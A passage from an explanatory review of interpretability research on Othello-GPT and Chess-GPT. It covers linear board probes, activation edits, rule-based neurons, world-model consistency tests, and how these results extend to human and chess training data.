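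Two papers from 2026 repeated the edit at every layer with similar success. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained new networks of the same size on Othello and on games with altered rules, and could steer their predictions with it. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* reports almost no errors over 1,000 samples, even when several squares were changed at once, which had been fragile in Nanda's early attempts. It counts errors somewhat differently, treating any move with a probability above 1% as predicted. For each sample, the researchers tried every combination of ten strengths per square, or 1,000 combinations for three squares. If the figures are for the best combination for each sample, they show that some choice of strengths works every time, which is a weaker result than one fixed strength working throughout.

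### Where edits fail

Editing a single layer is much less reliable. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed properly only if they edited enough layers. Hazineh and colleagues studied single-layer edits in more detail, using their own eight-layer network. At a given point in a game, they chose two possible next moves and played one. They then edited the vector after one layer so that their linear probe would decode the board the other move would have produced. If the network used the board at that layer, its scores for the following move should become more similar to those it would give after the other move. They measured this with cosine similarity, averaged over 50 games.

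The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no visible effect in the last two layers, although the probe was close to its highest accuracy there. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network finishes computing the board state in its middle layers and uses it there to choose moves. By the seventh layer, a probe could still read the board state, but the network would no longer use it. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that edits confined to the deepest layers fail.

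Hazineh and colleagues suggest that late in the game the network may fall back on "surface statistics", because few possible continuations remain. Nanda and colleagues' result of 0.112 after move 30 counts against a complete switch, because the predictions still followed the board when they edited every layer. The two experiments differ in the number of layers edited, the size of the edit and the measure of success, so their results are compatible if the board still matters late in the game but editing one layer is no longer enough to change the predictions.

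Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. One with a single layer and a single attention head still predicted a legal move about 95% of the time, and a linear probe read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of larger ones. But editing that board did not affect the predictions as expected. A network with four layers and one head responded to edits much like the full-sized one. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that the shallow networks represent the board without using it, which would make them a real case where a probe can decode information that the model does not use.

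The one-layer result is weaker evidence than it seems because the edit comes after the only layer, when essentially all that remains is the matrix that produces the 60 scores. A weighted sum can't compute "C0 is empty and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", so an edit at that point was very unlikely to produce the right legal moves, whatever the network had done before. The layer's MLP might have used a partial board assembled by its attention heads, and this experiment would not have detected it. The same caution applies to the eighth layer of the full network. The result does show that a probe can read a board at a point where the network can no longer use it.

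An edit in a middle layer often needs support from further edits, possibly because the board information exists in more than one place. Each layer adds to the residual stream without clearing it, so later layers may still use traces of the true board that earlier layers wrote. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg similarly say that if several layers of a transformer read and write the same world model, changing it effectively may require edits at several layers. Dropout may have added to the redundancy. Li and colleagues used it when training Othello-GPT, and it sets randomly chosen activations to zero, which penalises a network for depending on any single one. Nanda thinks the network therefore probably doesn't keep exactly one dimension per feature.

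Another explanation is self-repair. In 2023, McGrath and others reported that when they disabled part of a language model, later parts changed their output to compensate. They called this the "Hydra effect". Nanda and colleagues suggest that Othello-GPT may do something similar. Nanda had already seen a hint of this. The last MLP normally lowered the score of one particular move, but lowered it less when he interfered with an earlier part of the network.

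The disc on c4 that the sixth layer changed back could fit either explanation. For example, an edit might change the coordinate for "mine" on c4 from +3 to −3. If the next two layers each add 2, as they would have without the edit, the coordinate rises to −1 and then to +1, and the disc is "mine" again although no part of the network has reacted to the edit. In self-repair, the layers would add more than usual because of the edit. To tell the two apart, one would have to compare what each layer adds with and without the edit, which the probe's reading alone does not show.

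### Is there only one board to edit?

If a network kept two copies of the board, an edit to one might fail because the other was intact. The ablation in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* seems to rule out a second copy. The researchers deleted the two directions per square that their probe read after layer 5, and a new probe was then only 33% accurate. They describe this as "confirming uniqueness" of the representation.

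The 33% accuracy is suspiciously low. Random guessing would score 33%, but the three labels are not equally common. Always answering "empty" is right nearly half the time, and Nanda and colleagues' baseline of picking the most common label for each square and move scored 61.8%. A properly trained probe should do at least as well as a constant answer, even if the activations contain no information about the board. The 33% would make sense if the researchers weighted the three labels equally when scoring, but they describe it only as accuracy on the same test set. Otherwise, it suggests that the new probe did not train properly, in which case we can learn little from its failure about what information was left.

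A drop all the way to chance would also be surprising because removing the direction a probe uses usually leaves some information about the feature. Suppose one activation holds m + n and another holds n, where m is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and n is independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best linear probe subtracts the second activation from the first and recovers m exactly. Deleting that direction leaves only the sum of the two activations, m + 2n, whose sign still matches m 69% of the time. A new probe can therefore beat chance even though the activations contain no second copy of m. Nanda had proposed a more gradual version of the test, in which one trains a probe, trains another on the part of the residual stream orthogonal to it, and continues until accuracy is poor.

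Even if the 33% figure is sound, it concerns only linear information in the vector at the current move, after one layer. The test did not cover the vectors at earlier moves, which are a likely source of the information that undoes edits. A nonlinear copy of the board could also have survived. The result shows at most that the network has no second linear record of the board at that point that a probe could easily find.

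### What a successful edit establishes

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg distinguish two ways a world model can affect a network's output. It is *causal* if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the way the world model predicts. In their example, a network trained on Amazon reviews had a neuron that tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Fixing the neuron's value made the generated text positive or negative but did not determine the words. A world model is *causally complete* if its state determines the whole output. For Othello-GPT, this would mean that games that reach the same board, with the same player to move, always receive the same predictions.

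The edits show that Othello-GPT uses the linear board to pick its moves. In thousands of cases, including boards that no legal game can produce, changing one square made the model predict almost exactly the moves that are legal on the new board. This would be unlikely if the later layers ignored the directions the probe found.

Successful edits along the probe directions do not show that the network uses exactly those directions. Chawla and colleagues trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a variant in which captured discs disappear instead of flipping. The probe directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, an angle of 48 degrees. Yet edits to one game's board worked nearly as well with the other game's probe as with its own. A push along a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.67 to the right one still has 67% of its strength along the right one,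 and the rest may go in directions that later layers don't read. Nanda had expected this, noting that a probe with a similarity of 0.7 to the true direction "might work totally fine". Chawla and colleagues caution that editing all layers at once may push harder than necessary.

Successful edits also can't show how the model organises the board, because edits that assume different structures can all work. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* compared edits that use separate directions for each square, edits that treat a square and its state as two parts bound together, and edits that further split the square into row and column. All three brought the errors close to zero.

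The edits can't support the much stronger claim that the board fully explains the network's moves, partly because the edits are so strong. If the network also uses shortcuts based directly on the moves played, a large enough push along the board directions could outweigh them and produce a perfect score, even if the shortcuts affect many predictions in normal play. Removing the board directions and checking whether the network can still find legal moves would test how much it depends on them, but the uniqueness experiment removed them only to train a new probe. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who all worked on the original Othello-GPT paper, accept that the network uses "a variety of brittle heuristics" alongside its world model.

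## Is there one board model behind the probe, or many local rules?

A network could compute the board state with one general procedure for flipping discs that works anywhere on the board, as a short computer program would. Or it could use thousands of small rules, each covering a few squares and only usually right, whose contributions add up to the correct board. This second possibility is usually called a "bag of heuristics". Probes and edits can't distinguish the two, because both would leave a linear board in the residual stream for later layers to use. To tell them apart, researchers have to analyze individual heads and neurons, or test the network in ways that would expose gaps between the rules.

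### Reading empty squares from the list of moves

The easiest part of the board to compute is which squares are empty, because that depends only on which tokens have appeared. The network has to collect the tokens so far, and Nanda and colleagues worked out how it does this. An attention head takes the vector at an earlier position, multiplies it by two weight matrices, V and O, and adds the result to the current position. For a move on A4, a head in the first layer therefore passes on

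played(A4) = Emb(A4) · V · O

where Emb(A4) is the vector with which the move enters the network. Nanda and colleagues compared this with the probe's direction for "A4 is empty". Taking the best-matching head for each square, the cosine similarity averaged −0.862 over the 60 squares, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.035 in size. The "empty" direction thus mostly means "not played", and the network can compute it straight from its input. The first attention heads are enough to raise the probe's accuracy at separating empty from occupied squares from 76.8% to 98.9%, before any MLP has run.

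That comparison used only the weights, so Nanda and colleagues also checked what happens during games. They took 4,569 partial games containing a particular move, such as A4, and replaced that move with a different one that kept the game legal. They then measured how much each first-layer head changed the probe's estimate that A4 was empty. Which heads changed the estimate depended on who had played A4. Two of the eight heads attend only to moves by the player about to move, and three attend only to the opponent's. Each of these heads switches between the odd and the even moves from one position to the next.

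This is probably where the mine/theirs encoding begins. A head that collects only the opponent's moves can mark every square it finds as "theirs" without determining whether the opponent is Black or White. (Counting odd and even moves gives the wrong answer after a forfeited turn, because none of the 60 tokens stands for a pass.) But these heads alone produce the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. In Garg's comparison, roughly that board was 81% accurate, so the network still has to compute the flips.

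### Flips without replaying the game

A person following a game updates the board after each move. A transformer can't do this for a whole game, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed for previous moves. If layer 5 finishes the board for move 19, layer 6 is the first that can use that board at move 20, and layer 7 is the first that can use the result at move 21. Nanda and colleagues point out that replaying a game this way would take one layer per move, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight. It has to compute many flips in parallel, from information about earlier moves that is itself unfinished.

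Parallel computation can be exact. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that transformers with few layers can in principle represent any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Othello is such a machine, though a very large one. The proof does not establish whether training produces such a representation.

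Nanda and colleagues' probe showed that the network linearly represents which discs the latest move flipped. A program that updated the board move by move would need this information, because the flipped discs and the new disc are exactly the difference between the previous board and the current one. The network can't update that way, so Nanda and colleagues found the result puzzling and took it as a hint about the rest of the computation.

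They also tested whether the network uses this information. In each test case, they chose a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the "flipped" direction for its square, which should make the network behave as if the flip had not happened. The average error against the legal moves on the board without that flip fell from 1.686 to 0.486, a reduction of about 71%, compared with 96% from adding the mine/theirs directions in the main experiment.

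This result is hard to interpret because the two features overlap. Every disc flipped by the latest move belongs to the player who just moved, so it is also "theirs" for the player about to move. A probe trained to detect "flipped" may have learned part of the "theirs" direction, in which case subtracting the probe's direction would edit the board representation directly. The experiment shows that this direction affects the network's predictions, but the network may not have a separate step that uses "flipped" to update the board.

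### The right moves before the right board

If Othello-GPT always computed the board and then the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this at every stage of the game. They found the earliest layer at which their probes classified all 64 squares correctly. They then applied the network's final output matrix to the residual stream after each layer to find the earliest layer at which the top N moves were exactly the N legal ones.

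From about move 30, the model sometimes got the legal moves right before it got the board right, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The standard for the board is stricter, since one wrong square anywhere counts as failure, so Nanda and colleagues tried two looser standards. The pattern remained both when only 90% of the squares had to be right and when only the squares that make each legal move playable had to be right.

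Late in a game, legal moves are also much easier to find. If three squares are empty and all three are legal, a network that represents only which squares are empty will rank those three moves highest. Othello-GPT has this information after its first attention heads. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it combines "empty" with other simple features, such as whether a square is on the border or surrounded by the player's own discs. These shortcuts would be local rules that don't depend on most of the board.

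Local rules don't replace the board model, since edits to the board representation still change the predictions after move 30. Nanda and colleagues propose either that several circuits work in parallel or that early layers produce a rough prediction, which later layers refine using the board representation. Their other results fit gradual refinement, because both the board representation and the predicted moves become more accurate from layer to layer, and the probes for different layers have similar directions.

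The network's representation of the board becomes less accurate near the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network tracks the board less closely because shortcuts are enough to predict moves, or uses shortcuts because it cannot track the board well. Training on random games probably encourages less accurate tracking, since the objective is only to predict moves, and disc ownership adds little to those predictions when every empty square is legal.

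### Neurons that follow rules

Stronger evidence for local rules comes from single neurons. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes earlier reverse-engineering of a second-layer neuron that implements the rule that if a player has just moved on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 should all shift towards "theirs". The rule is correct when the move captures the discs on B4 and C4 between A4 and another of the mover's discs on D4, because B4, C4 and D4 then all belong to the next player's opponent. But the rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4, or on whether there is a disc on D4. If D4 is empty, the move captured nothing along that line, and the neuron pushes at least one square towards the wrong answer, which other parts of the network have to outweigh.

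The same earlier work found neurons in later layers that detect patterns making a particular move legal, much like Nanda's neuron 1393. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* searched for such neurons systematically. For every MLP neuron, the researchers trained a *decision tree*, a flow chart of yes/no questions, to predict the neuron's activation from the state of the game. The questions covered whether a square is mine, theirs or empty, which move came last, and which discs it flipped. They fitted each tree on 6,000 games and limited it to four questions in a row. They then converted the branches that lead to high activation into a written rule of the form "(A and B and C) or (D and E and F)".

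In layer 5, counting from zero, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). Such neurons were concentrated in layers 5 and 6, where the network picks legal moves. Trees did better than two simpler methods (a sparse weighted sum of the same inputs and a standard rule-learning algorithm), which suggests that the combinations of conditions matter.

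A good description of a neuron may still miss what it contributes, so the researchers replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply when they instead deleted those neurons or fixed them at their average activation.

They also ran a more precise test on each of the 60 playable squares. For each square, they picked two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, for example one along a diagonal and one along a row. They then set to zero the neurons whose written rules matched the diagonal pattern. This should hurt the prediction much more when the diagonal makes the move legal than when the row does. The results below are averages over squares, from a test set of 500 games. The right-hand columns leave out the 12 squares next to the starting discs, where the method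 worked poorly.

| Effect on the square's predicted move | Target pattern, 60 squares | Other pattern, 60 squares | Target pattern, 48 squares | Other pattern, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Share of cases falling below 10% of the original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Share falling below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
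| Share falling below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly do some of what their rules describe. But the 5 to 10 times stronger effect on the target pattern, reported in the paper's summary, holds only for the two strictest measures on the 48 easier squares. The average fall in probability was about twice as large for the target pattern. More importantly, even on those 48 squares, about two thirds of the moves kept more than a tenth of their probability without the neurons that supposedly detect them. The researchers conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

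The trees' limits may explain some of what is missing. Recognising that a move captures n discs along a line requires checking n + 2 squares: the empty one, the n enemy discs, and the friendly disc at the end. Four checks are enough for a capture of one or two discs but not for a longer one. Other missing parts may not be rule-like at all. The paper cites 2025 work by Maar that identified global "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership across moves and don't reduce to rules about particular squares.

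### Do the squares share a code?

If the board were only a by-product of separate rules, there would be no obvious reason for the directions for different squares to have anything in common. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* looked for such common structure. In place of 192 separate directions, its probe gives each square s a vector r_s and each state c (mine, theirs or empty) a vector f_c. It turns the residual stream into a matrix B and computes

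score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

The vector f for "theirs" is therefore the same for all 64 squares. The probe used 52 numbers per square and two per state, and still reached 99% accuracy with 58% of the linear probe's parameters. One of the two numbers per state separates empty from occupied squares, and the other separates the current player's discs from the opponent's.

Any large table of numbers can be compressed somewhat, so the researchers also compressed the linear probe's 192 directions with a standard method that doesn't know about squares and states. With the same number of parameters, its accuracy was only 85%. However, the new type of probe also reached 99% accuracy when they replaced Othello-GPT's activations with artificial ones, made by giving every combination of square and state its own random vector and adding up the 64 that apply. These vectors have no shared structure, so a high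 score does not show that Othello-GPT has a shared code for ownership.

The geometry of the square vectors is the better evidence. The probe was not given any information about which squares are adjacent, but about 60% of the nearest neighbours among the vectors were real neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. The figure was 24% for the random activations, presumably because neighbouring squares tend to be filled and owned together in real games, and 3% for a probe trained on boards with random discs.

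So Othello-GPT's activations contain information about the board's layout that the statistics of the game don't fully explain. A single map of the board would produce this, but local rules might too. The neuron that fires for A4 writes to three adjacent squares at once, and if thousands of neurons do the same along other lines, the directions for neighbouring squares could end up related. The researchers do not claim that the network itself stores squares and owners as separate parts, and they leave its mechanisms for later work.

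### What happens when a move breaks the rules

A network that has learned the rules of Othello should rarely break them. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games, sampling each move from its predicted probabilities, and 115 of the games contained an illegal move. At 58 moves per game, that is an error rate of about 0.2% per move, roughly twenty times the 0.01% that Li and colleagues measured. The two figures are compatible because Li and colleagues checked only the most probable move, while sampling sometimes picks illegal moves to which the network gives a small probability.

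The board record follows the flipping rule closely. Cao and colleagues collected 1,000 positions in which the last move flipped exactly one disc, and compared each with the same game ending in a different legal move that did not flip that disc. The probe's score for "mine" over "theirs" on the disc differed by 14 between the two versions, a change in the odds by a factor of about a million. Only the last move differed, so the network must have worked out how that move affected the disc.

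Cao and colleagues then fed the network three kinds of illegal moves: moves onto an occupied square, moves onto an empty square that capture nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. A linear probe on the residual stream distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Its accuracy was 78% when also classifying the kind of violation, compared with 25% for guessing. It was least accurate for moves onto occupied squares.

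That is surprising if the network checks each move against the rules, since an occupied square is the simplest violation to detect and the network represents which squares are occupied almost from the start. But its training included no illegal moves and never rewarded it for detecting one. When a token appears a second time, the heads that collect moves may just mark the square as played again, which would leave little sign that the move was illegal.

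Cao and colleagues also looked for a sign of illegal moves that needs no labelled examples. They measured how far the residual stream moves between one turn and the next,

d_t = ‖z_t − z_(t−1)‖

where z_t is the vector after layer 5 at move t. They compared this with the typical distance at the same stage of legal games and averaged over a few moves on either side. Illegal moves tended to go with unusually short steps. A randomly chosen illegal move got a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For moves that capture nothing, the figure was 76%. It rose to 75% for illegal moves as a whole when they took the distances in a *sparse autoencoder*, a separately trained network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a small number of features from a large dictionary.

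One possible explanation is that the network has more of its board to update after a legal move, which always flips at least one disc, than after a move that captures nothing. If so, a short step is a sign that few discs flipped, and the network has no mechanism for detecting illegal moves. Either a general flipping procedure or a set of local rules would produce this pattern. Cao and colleagues describe the link as a correlation.

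### Same position, same predictions

Local rules could be so accurate that studying the neurons misleads us about how the network behaves. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network's predictions are consistent with any single board, without looking inside the network.

They first argue that legal next moves are weak evidence that a model tracks the state of the game. Suppose that two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh doesn't track the state of the game, yet its next move is legal more than 99% of the time. The columns differ in how full they are, but only a long sequence of moves reveals the difference. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classical result about finite automata, guarantees that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and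 not from the other, but that sequence may be much longer than one move.

Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this:

- *Compression* takes two move sequences that lead to the same state. Every continuation that the model accepts after one, it should also accept after the other.
- *Distinction* takes two sequences that lead to different states, and compares the shortest continuations that separate them in reality with those that separate them according to the model.

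The model accepts a continuation if it assigns every token in the continuation a probability above a small threshold, 1% in the main experiments. Compression is close to a test of what Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call causal completeness.

The tests can fail even when a probe succeeds. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, where the state is the current intersection together with the destination. These are their scores, with 1.00 as the best possible:

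| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Linear probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with noise | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The transformer trained on random walks is the closest counterpart to Othello-GPT, which also learned from random legal moves. A linear probe could read the current location from the transformer almost perfectly, but about half the time the model still treated two routes to the same state differently. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the model's directions had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

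Othello-GPT did better when trained on random games. Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to both of Li and colleagues' networks, and this one scored well on compression and distinction. It also produced almost perfect games however many of its moves they replaced with other legal ones. The network trained on championship games did poorly on both measures, and gave different continuations for most pairs of openings that lead to the same board. Cao and colleagues, summing up the same results, note that replacing even a small fraction of its moves made most of its games invalid.

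Part of the championship version's low score may reflect its data. It learned which moves strong players choose, and players who reach a position by different openings may prefer different continuations. A legal move that nobody plays can also fall below the threshold. But this doesn't explain the illegal moves after a detour. Li and colleagues had already found far more illegal moves and a less accurate board in the championship version, so Vafa and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that the older measures made the two networks look similar. The new tests show how much those differences matter once a game reaches unfamiliar positions.

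For the network trained on random games, passing these tests means that its rules, whatever they are, agree with one another well enough to behave like a board, but they may still fail sometimes. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) calls a model *sound* only if it picks a legal continuation after every legal sequence, so a single failure makes a model unsound. With an error rate of 0.01%, Othello-GPT is not sound, although failures this rare barely change an average over sampled positions.

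### What the network generalises from

The most direct challenge to the board model comes from a test of learning. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, argue that a model's real view of the world shows in how it extrapolates from a little new information. A physicist who thinks in terms of forces will generalise from a few observations differently from someone who has memorised orbits. They call their method an *inductive bias probe*. Applied to Othello, it works like this:

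1. Assign every board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the trained network on a small number of move sequences, each with the label of the board it leads to.
3. Record which labels the network then predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat with many new random labellings, and compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

Two numbers sum up the result:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same board)

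D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

If the network generalises by board, two sequences that reach the same board should get the same prediction, so R-IB should be high. Sequences that reach different boards should often get different predictions, so D-IB should be high too. A network that predicts the same label for everything has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. The test avoids the labelling problem that affected the first linear probes, because two boards that match in black and white, with the same player to move, also match in mine and theirs.

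Vafa and colleagues found that their Othello models had only a weak tendency to generalise by board. The models tended instead to group move sequences by which next moves were legal. They therefore tended to group different boards with the same legal moves together, even though the rest of the game could differ. The researchers describe the models they tested, in Othello and elsewhere, as behaving as if they had learned task-specific heuristics.

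This result is consistent with the evidence for a linear board in the middle layers. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move, and Hazineh and colleagues' edits suggest that it has finished using the board by the last two layers. The set of legal moves is then what is most prominent in the residual stream. A few rounds of fine-tuning may build on that, even if a probe can still read the full board. The result does count against the claim that a network which represents the board will also reason from it when given a new task. That claim may matter more to anyone who hopes to build on a model's internal picture of the world.

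### Local rules that write and read a board

A linear board and a bag of heuristics are compatible, because the first is a format for storing information and the second is a way of computing or using it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* also trained decision trees on the board as linear probes read it from the network, and these predicted the neurons' activations about as well as trees trained on the true board. The rule neurons in layers 5 and 6 could therefore be working from the linear board. If so, they carry out the step from the state to the output, which is the second half of a world model in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

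The network's need for many neurons also isn't evidence against a general rule. On an 8×8 board, there are 960 different lines of squares along which a move on one of the 60 playable squares can capture discs, an average of 16 per square. A program would check them with a loop, but a transformer's MLP can't loop over the squares within a single pass, so it needs separate weights to check each line. Othello-GPT has 8 × 2,048, or 16,384, MLP neurons, which is plenty. A complete set of correct detectors for all 960 lines would be the legality rule of Othello, written out in full. Evidence that it was only a bag of heuristics would have to show that some lines are missing or that some detectors are wrong in certain positions. The late-game shortcuts are a better candidate for heuristics, because they can give the right moves without checking the lines.

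The evidence for heuristics in the first half, from the moves to the board, is more suggestive, but there is less of it. The neuron for A4 follows a rule that is wrong in some ordinary positions, while an explicit version of the flipping rule would be right in all of them. But this is only one neuron, and the trees that worked well in layers 5 and 6 describe the earlier layers less well. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes those earlier layers as building the board in a distributed way, and the flip circuits that Maar reported suggest something more general than rules tied to single squares. How Othello-GPT works out thirty moves' worth of flips in about five layers is still the least understood part of the network.

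## Does the result hold for chess, human games and mixed rules?

Most of the evidence so far comes from the Othello-GPT trained on random games. Even Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probes misread far more of the board in the championship version, which was trained on human games. Nanda and colleagues found the linear board only in the random-game version. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, reports that the same techniques gave poor results on a model trained on human games, but he gives no figures. If linear boards appeared only after training on millions of random games, the finding would be of little use for understanding language models, because people don't write by choosing at random among the permitted words.

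Karvonen suspected the cause was too little data. The championship version had only about 112,000 training games, and few more human Othello games were available. Billions of human chess games are online, so he tested the idea in chess.

### Sixteen million chess games

Karvonen trained two networks, usually called Chess-GPT, on 16 million human games from the public database of the chess site Lichess. Both have 512-dimensional vectors and eight attention heads per layer. One has eight layers and 25 million parameters, like Othello-GPT, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million parameters.

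The networks read games as plain text, one character at a time, in the form "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The vocabulary has 32 characters, and each network is trained only to predict the next one. "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3, but the text doesn't give the square it came from, so a reader has to know where the knights stood to follow the game. The larger network's moves were legal 99.8% of the time and the smaller one's 99.6%. Memorised games can't explain this, because in a sample of 100 games, every one had reached a sequence of moves that wasn't in the training data by the tenth turn.

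For each of the 64 squares, Karvonen trained a linear probe to choose among 13 labels, one for an empty square and one for each player's six types of piece. He trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000. At the best layer, the probes labelled 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network and 99.1% in the smaller one.

The same probes scored about 75% on networks with random weights. At least half the squares are always empty, and early in a game most pieces are still where they started, so a probe can do fairly well from the length of the text alone. If 75% is the baseline in Garg's formula, the trained networks achieve 98% and 96% of the possible improvement. A baseline that used a summary of the moves would probably be higher, because chess pieces don't change colour as Othello discs do, and "Nf3" already gives the piece and its new square. Much of what remains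 is to work out which square the piece left.

Accuracy peaked at layer 6 of the smaller network and around layer 12 of the larger one, where it was slightly higher. Karvonen had expected a network to compute the board as early as possible, leaving more layers for choosing a move. The depth at which a board appears in one network therefore doesn't reliably predict where it will appear in a deeper one.

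### Was the amount of data the cause?

Chess-GPT shows that a model trained on human games can learn a linear board representation. It doesn't show that the championship version of Othello-GPT would have learned one with more data, because Karvonen changed the game and the notation as well as the number of games.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) provide a better comparison in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained chess networks of one design (12 layers, 86 million parameters) on different quantities of random and non-random games. These are their results, in percent, for ordinary next-token training. "Occupied squares" also includes empty squares on which the probe wrongly predicts a piece.

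| Training games | Legal moves | Linear probe, all squares | Linear probe, occupied squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3 | 84 | 60 |
| 2 million random | 99.1 | 92 | 79 |
| 10 million random | 99.9 | 96 | 88 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.4 | 90 | 75 |
| 8 million by chess engines | 99.8 | 96 | 89 |
| 16 million human (Lichess) | 99.9 | 97 | 92 |

Training on more games improved both the networks' moves and the probe's accuracy in recovering the board. With 500,000 games of either kind, the networks made legal moves about equally often, but the probe was more accurate on the network trained on high-quality games. That supports Karvonen's explanation. The comparison between kinds of game is only rough, because each network was tested on games like those it was trained on, and random games run longer and scatter the pieces more. Nobody in this line of work has trained Othello-GPT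 on several million human games, which would settle the question for Othello.

Human games have another drawback, which the legal-move rates hide. Balogh and Jelasity had each network play against an adversary that made only legal moves. At every turn, the adversary chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. It forced an error in 97% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games, but in only about 39% against the Lichess network. (Declaring the game over too early counts as an error, and accounted for about half of the 97%.)

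The Lichess network looks more reliable only when the game begins in a familiar position. The earlier games all opened with ten moves from its training data. When Balogh and Jelasity instead opened with 30 random legal moves by each player, the adversary beat the Lichess network in 86% of games. They suggest that a network trained on good play steers the game towards familiar positions, which hide the gaps in what it has learned. An accurate board representation in ordinary human games therefore doesn't show that the network can apply the rules of chess in every position.

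### Mine and theirs in chess

Karvonen followed Nanda and colleagues in labelling pieces "mine" and "theirs", but he trained one set of probes on positions with White to move and another on positions with Black to move. Within each set, "mine" always refers to the same colour, so white/black labels would have given the probes the same task under different names, as in Nanda's early test on the two halves of the Othello data. The 99.6% result shows that Chess-GPT stores the pieces linearly, but not which of the two encodings it uses. Finding that out would require training a single set of probes on all moves, once with each kind of label.

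Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) state in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* that linear probes in chess worked only with mine/theirs labels, not white/black ones. They cite Karvonen's earlier paper for this, but that paper doesn't compare the two labelings. Their own measurements can't compare them either, because they read the board only when White is about to move, when the two labelings are identical.

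Balogh and Jelasity's results suggest, by contrast, that the Lichess network stores more than mine/theirs. Their probes used white/black labels for both players' moves, and still correctly classified 97% of all squares and 92% of occupied ones. With only mine/theirs information, the probes should have had to guess the colour of most pieces, as in Othello.

Part of the explanation may be that a piece's colour is easier to guess in chess. A pawn on the second row is usually white because white pawns start there, and a linear probe can learn such regularities for each square. These clues become less reliable as the pieces spread out, and the probes get worse at identifying pieces later in the game. But the network may also store absolute colour. Swapping the colours and passing the turn changes the legal moves in chess, unlike in Othello, because white pawns move up the board and black pawns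 move down. Recording which side is White could therefore help a network predict legal moves.

The symmetry returns if the board is also turned upside down, and Karvonen and colleagues found one feature in Chess-GPT that seems to use this. It responds to a knight on e2 when Black is to move and to a knight on e7 when White is to move, which they interpret as "an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square from the opponent's back row". They also report that the features they could interpret usually described the position from the mover's side, such as "my king is pinned". They gave neither the network nor the search method these labels, so the features are better evidence for mine/theirs than Karvonen's probes. The evidence still depends on how the researchers interpreted examples.

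Chess-GPT's internal board may therefore mix both encodings. Another result from Balogh and Jelasity suggests that either is workable, since a transformer can evidently store absolute colours linearly. They trained a version of the Lichess network together with a white/black probe, rewarding the network for making the probe accurate. The probe then labelled over 99.9% of occupied squares correctly, and the network predicted moves almost exactly as well as before.

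### Deleting a piece

To test whether Chess-GPT uses its board, Karvonen tried to remove a piece from it. He found a piece that the network was about to move, such as the pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream at several layers. The text of the game stayed the same. He then sampled five moves from the network and checked whether each was legal on a board without the pawn. He did this for 5,000 positions. These are the percentages of legal moves:

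| Network | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |

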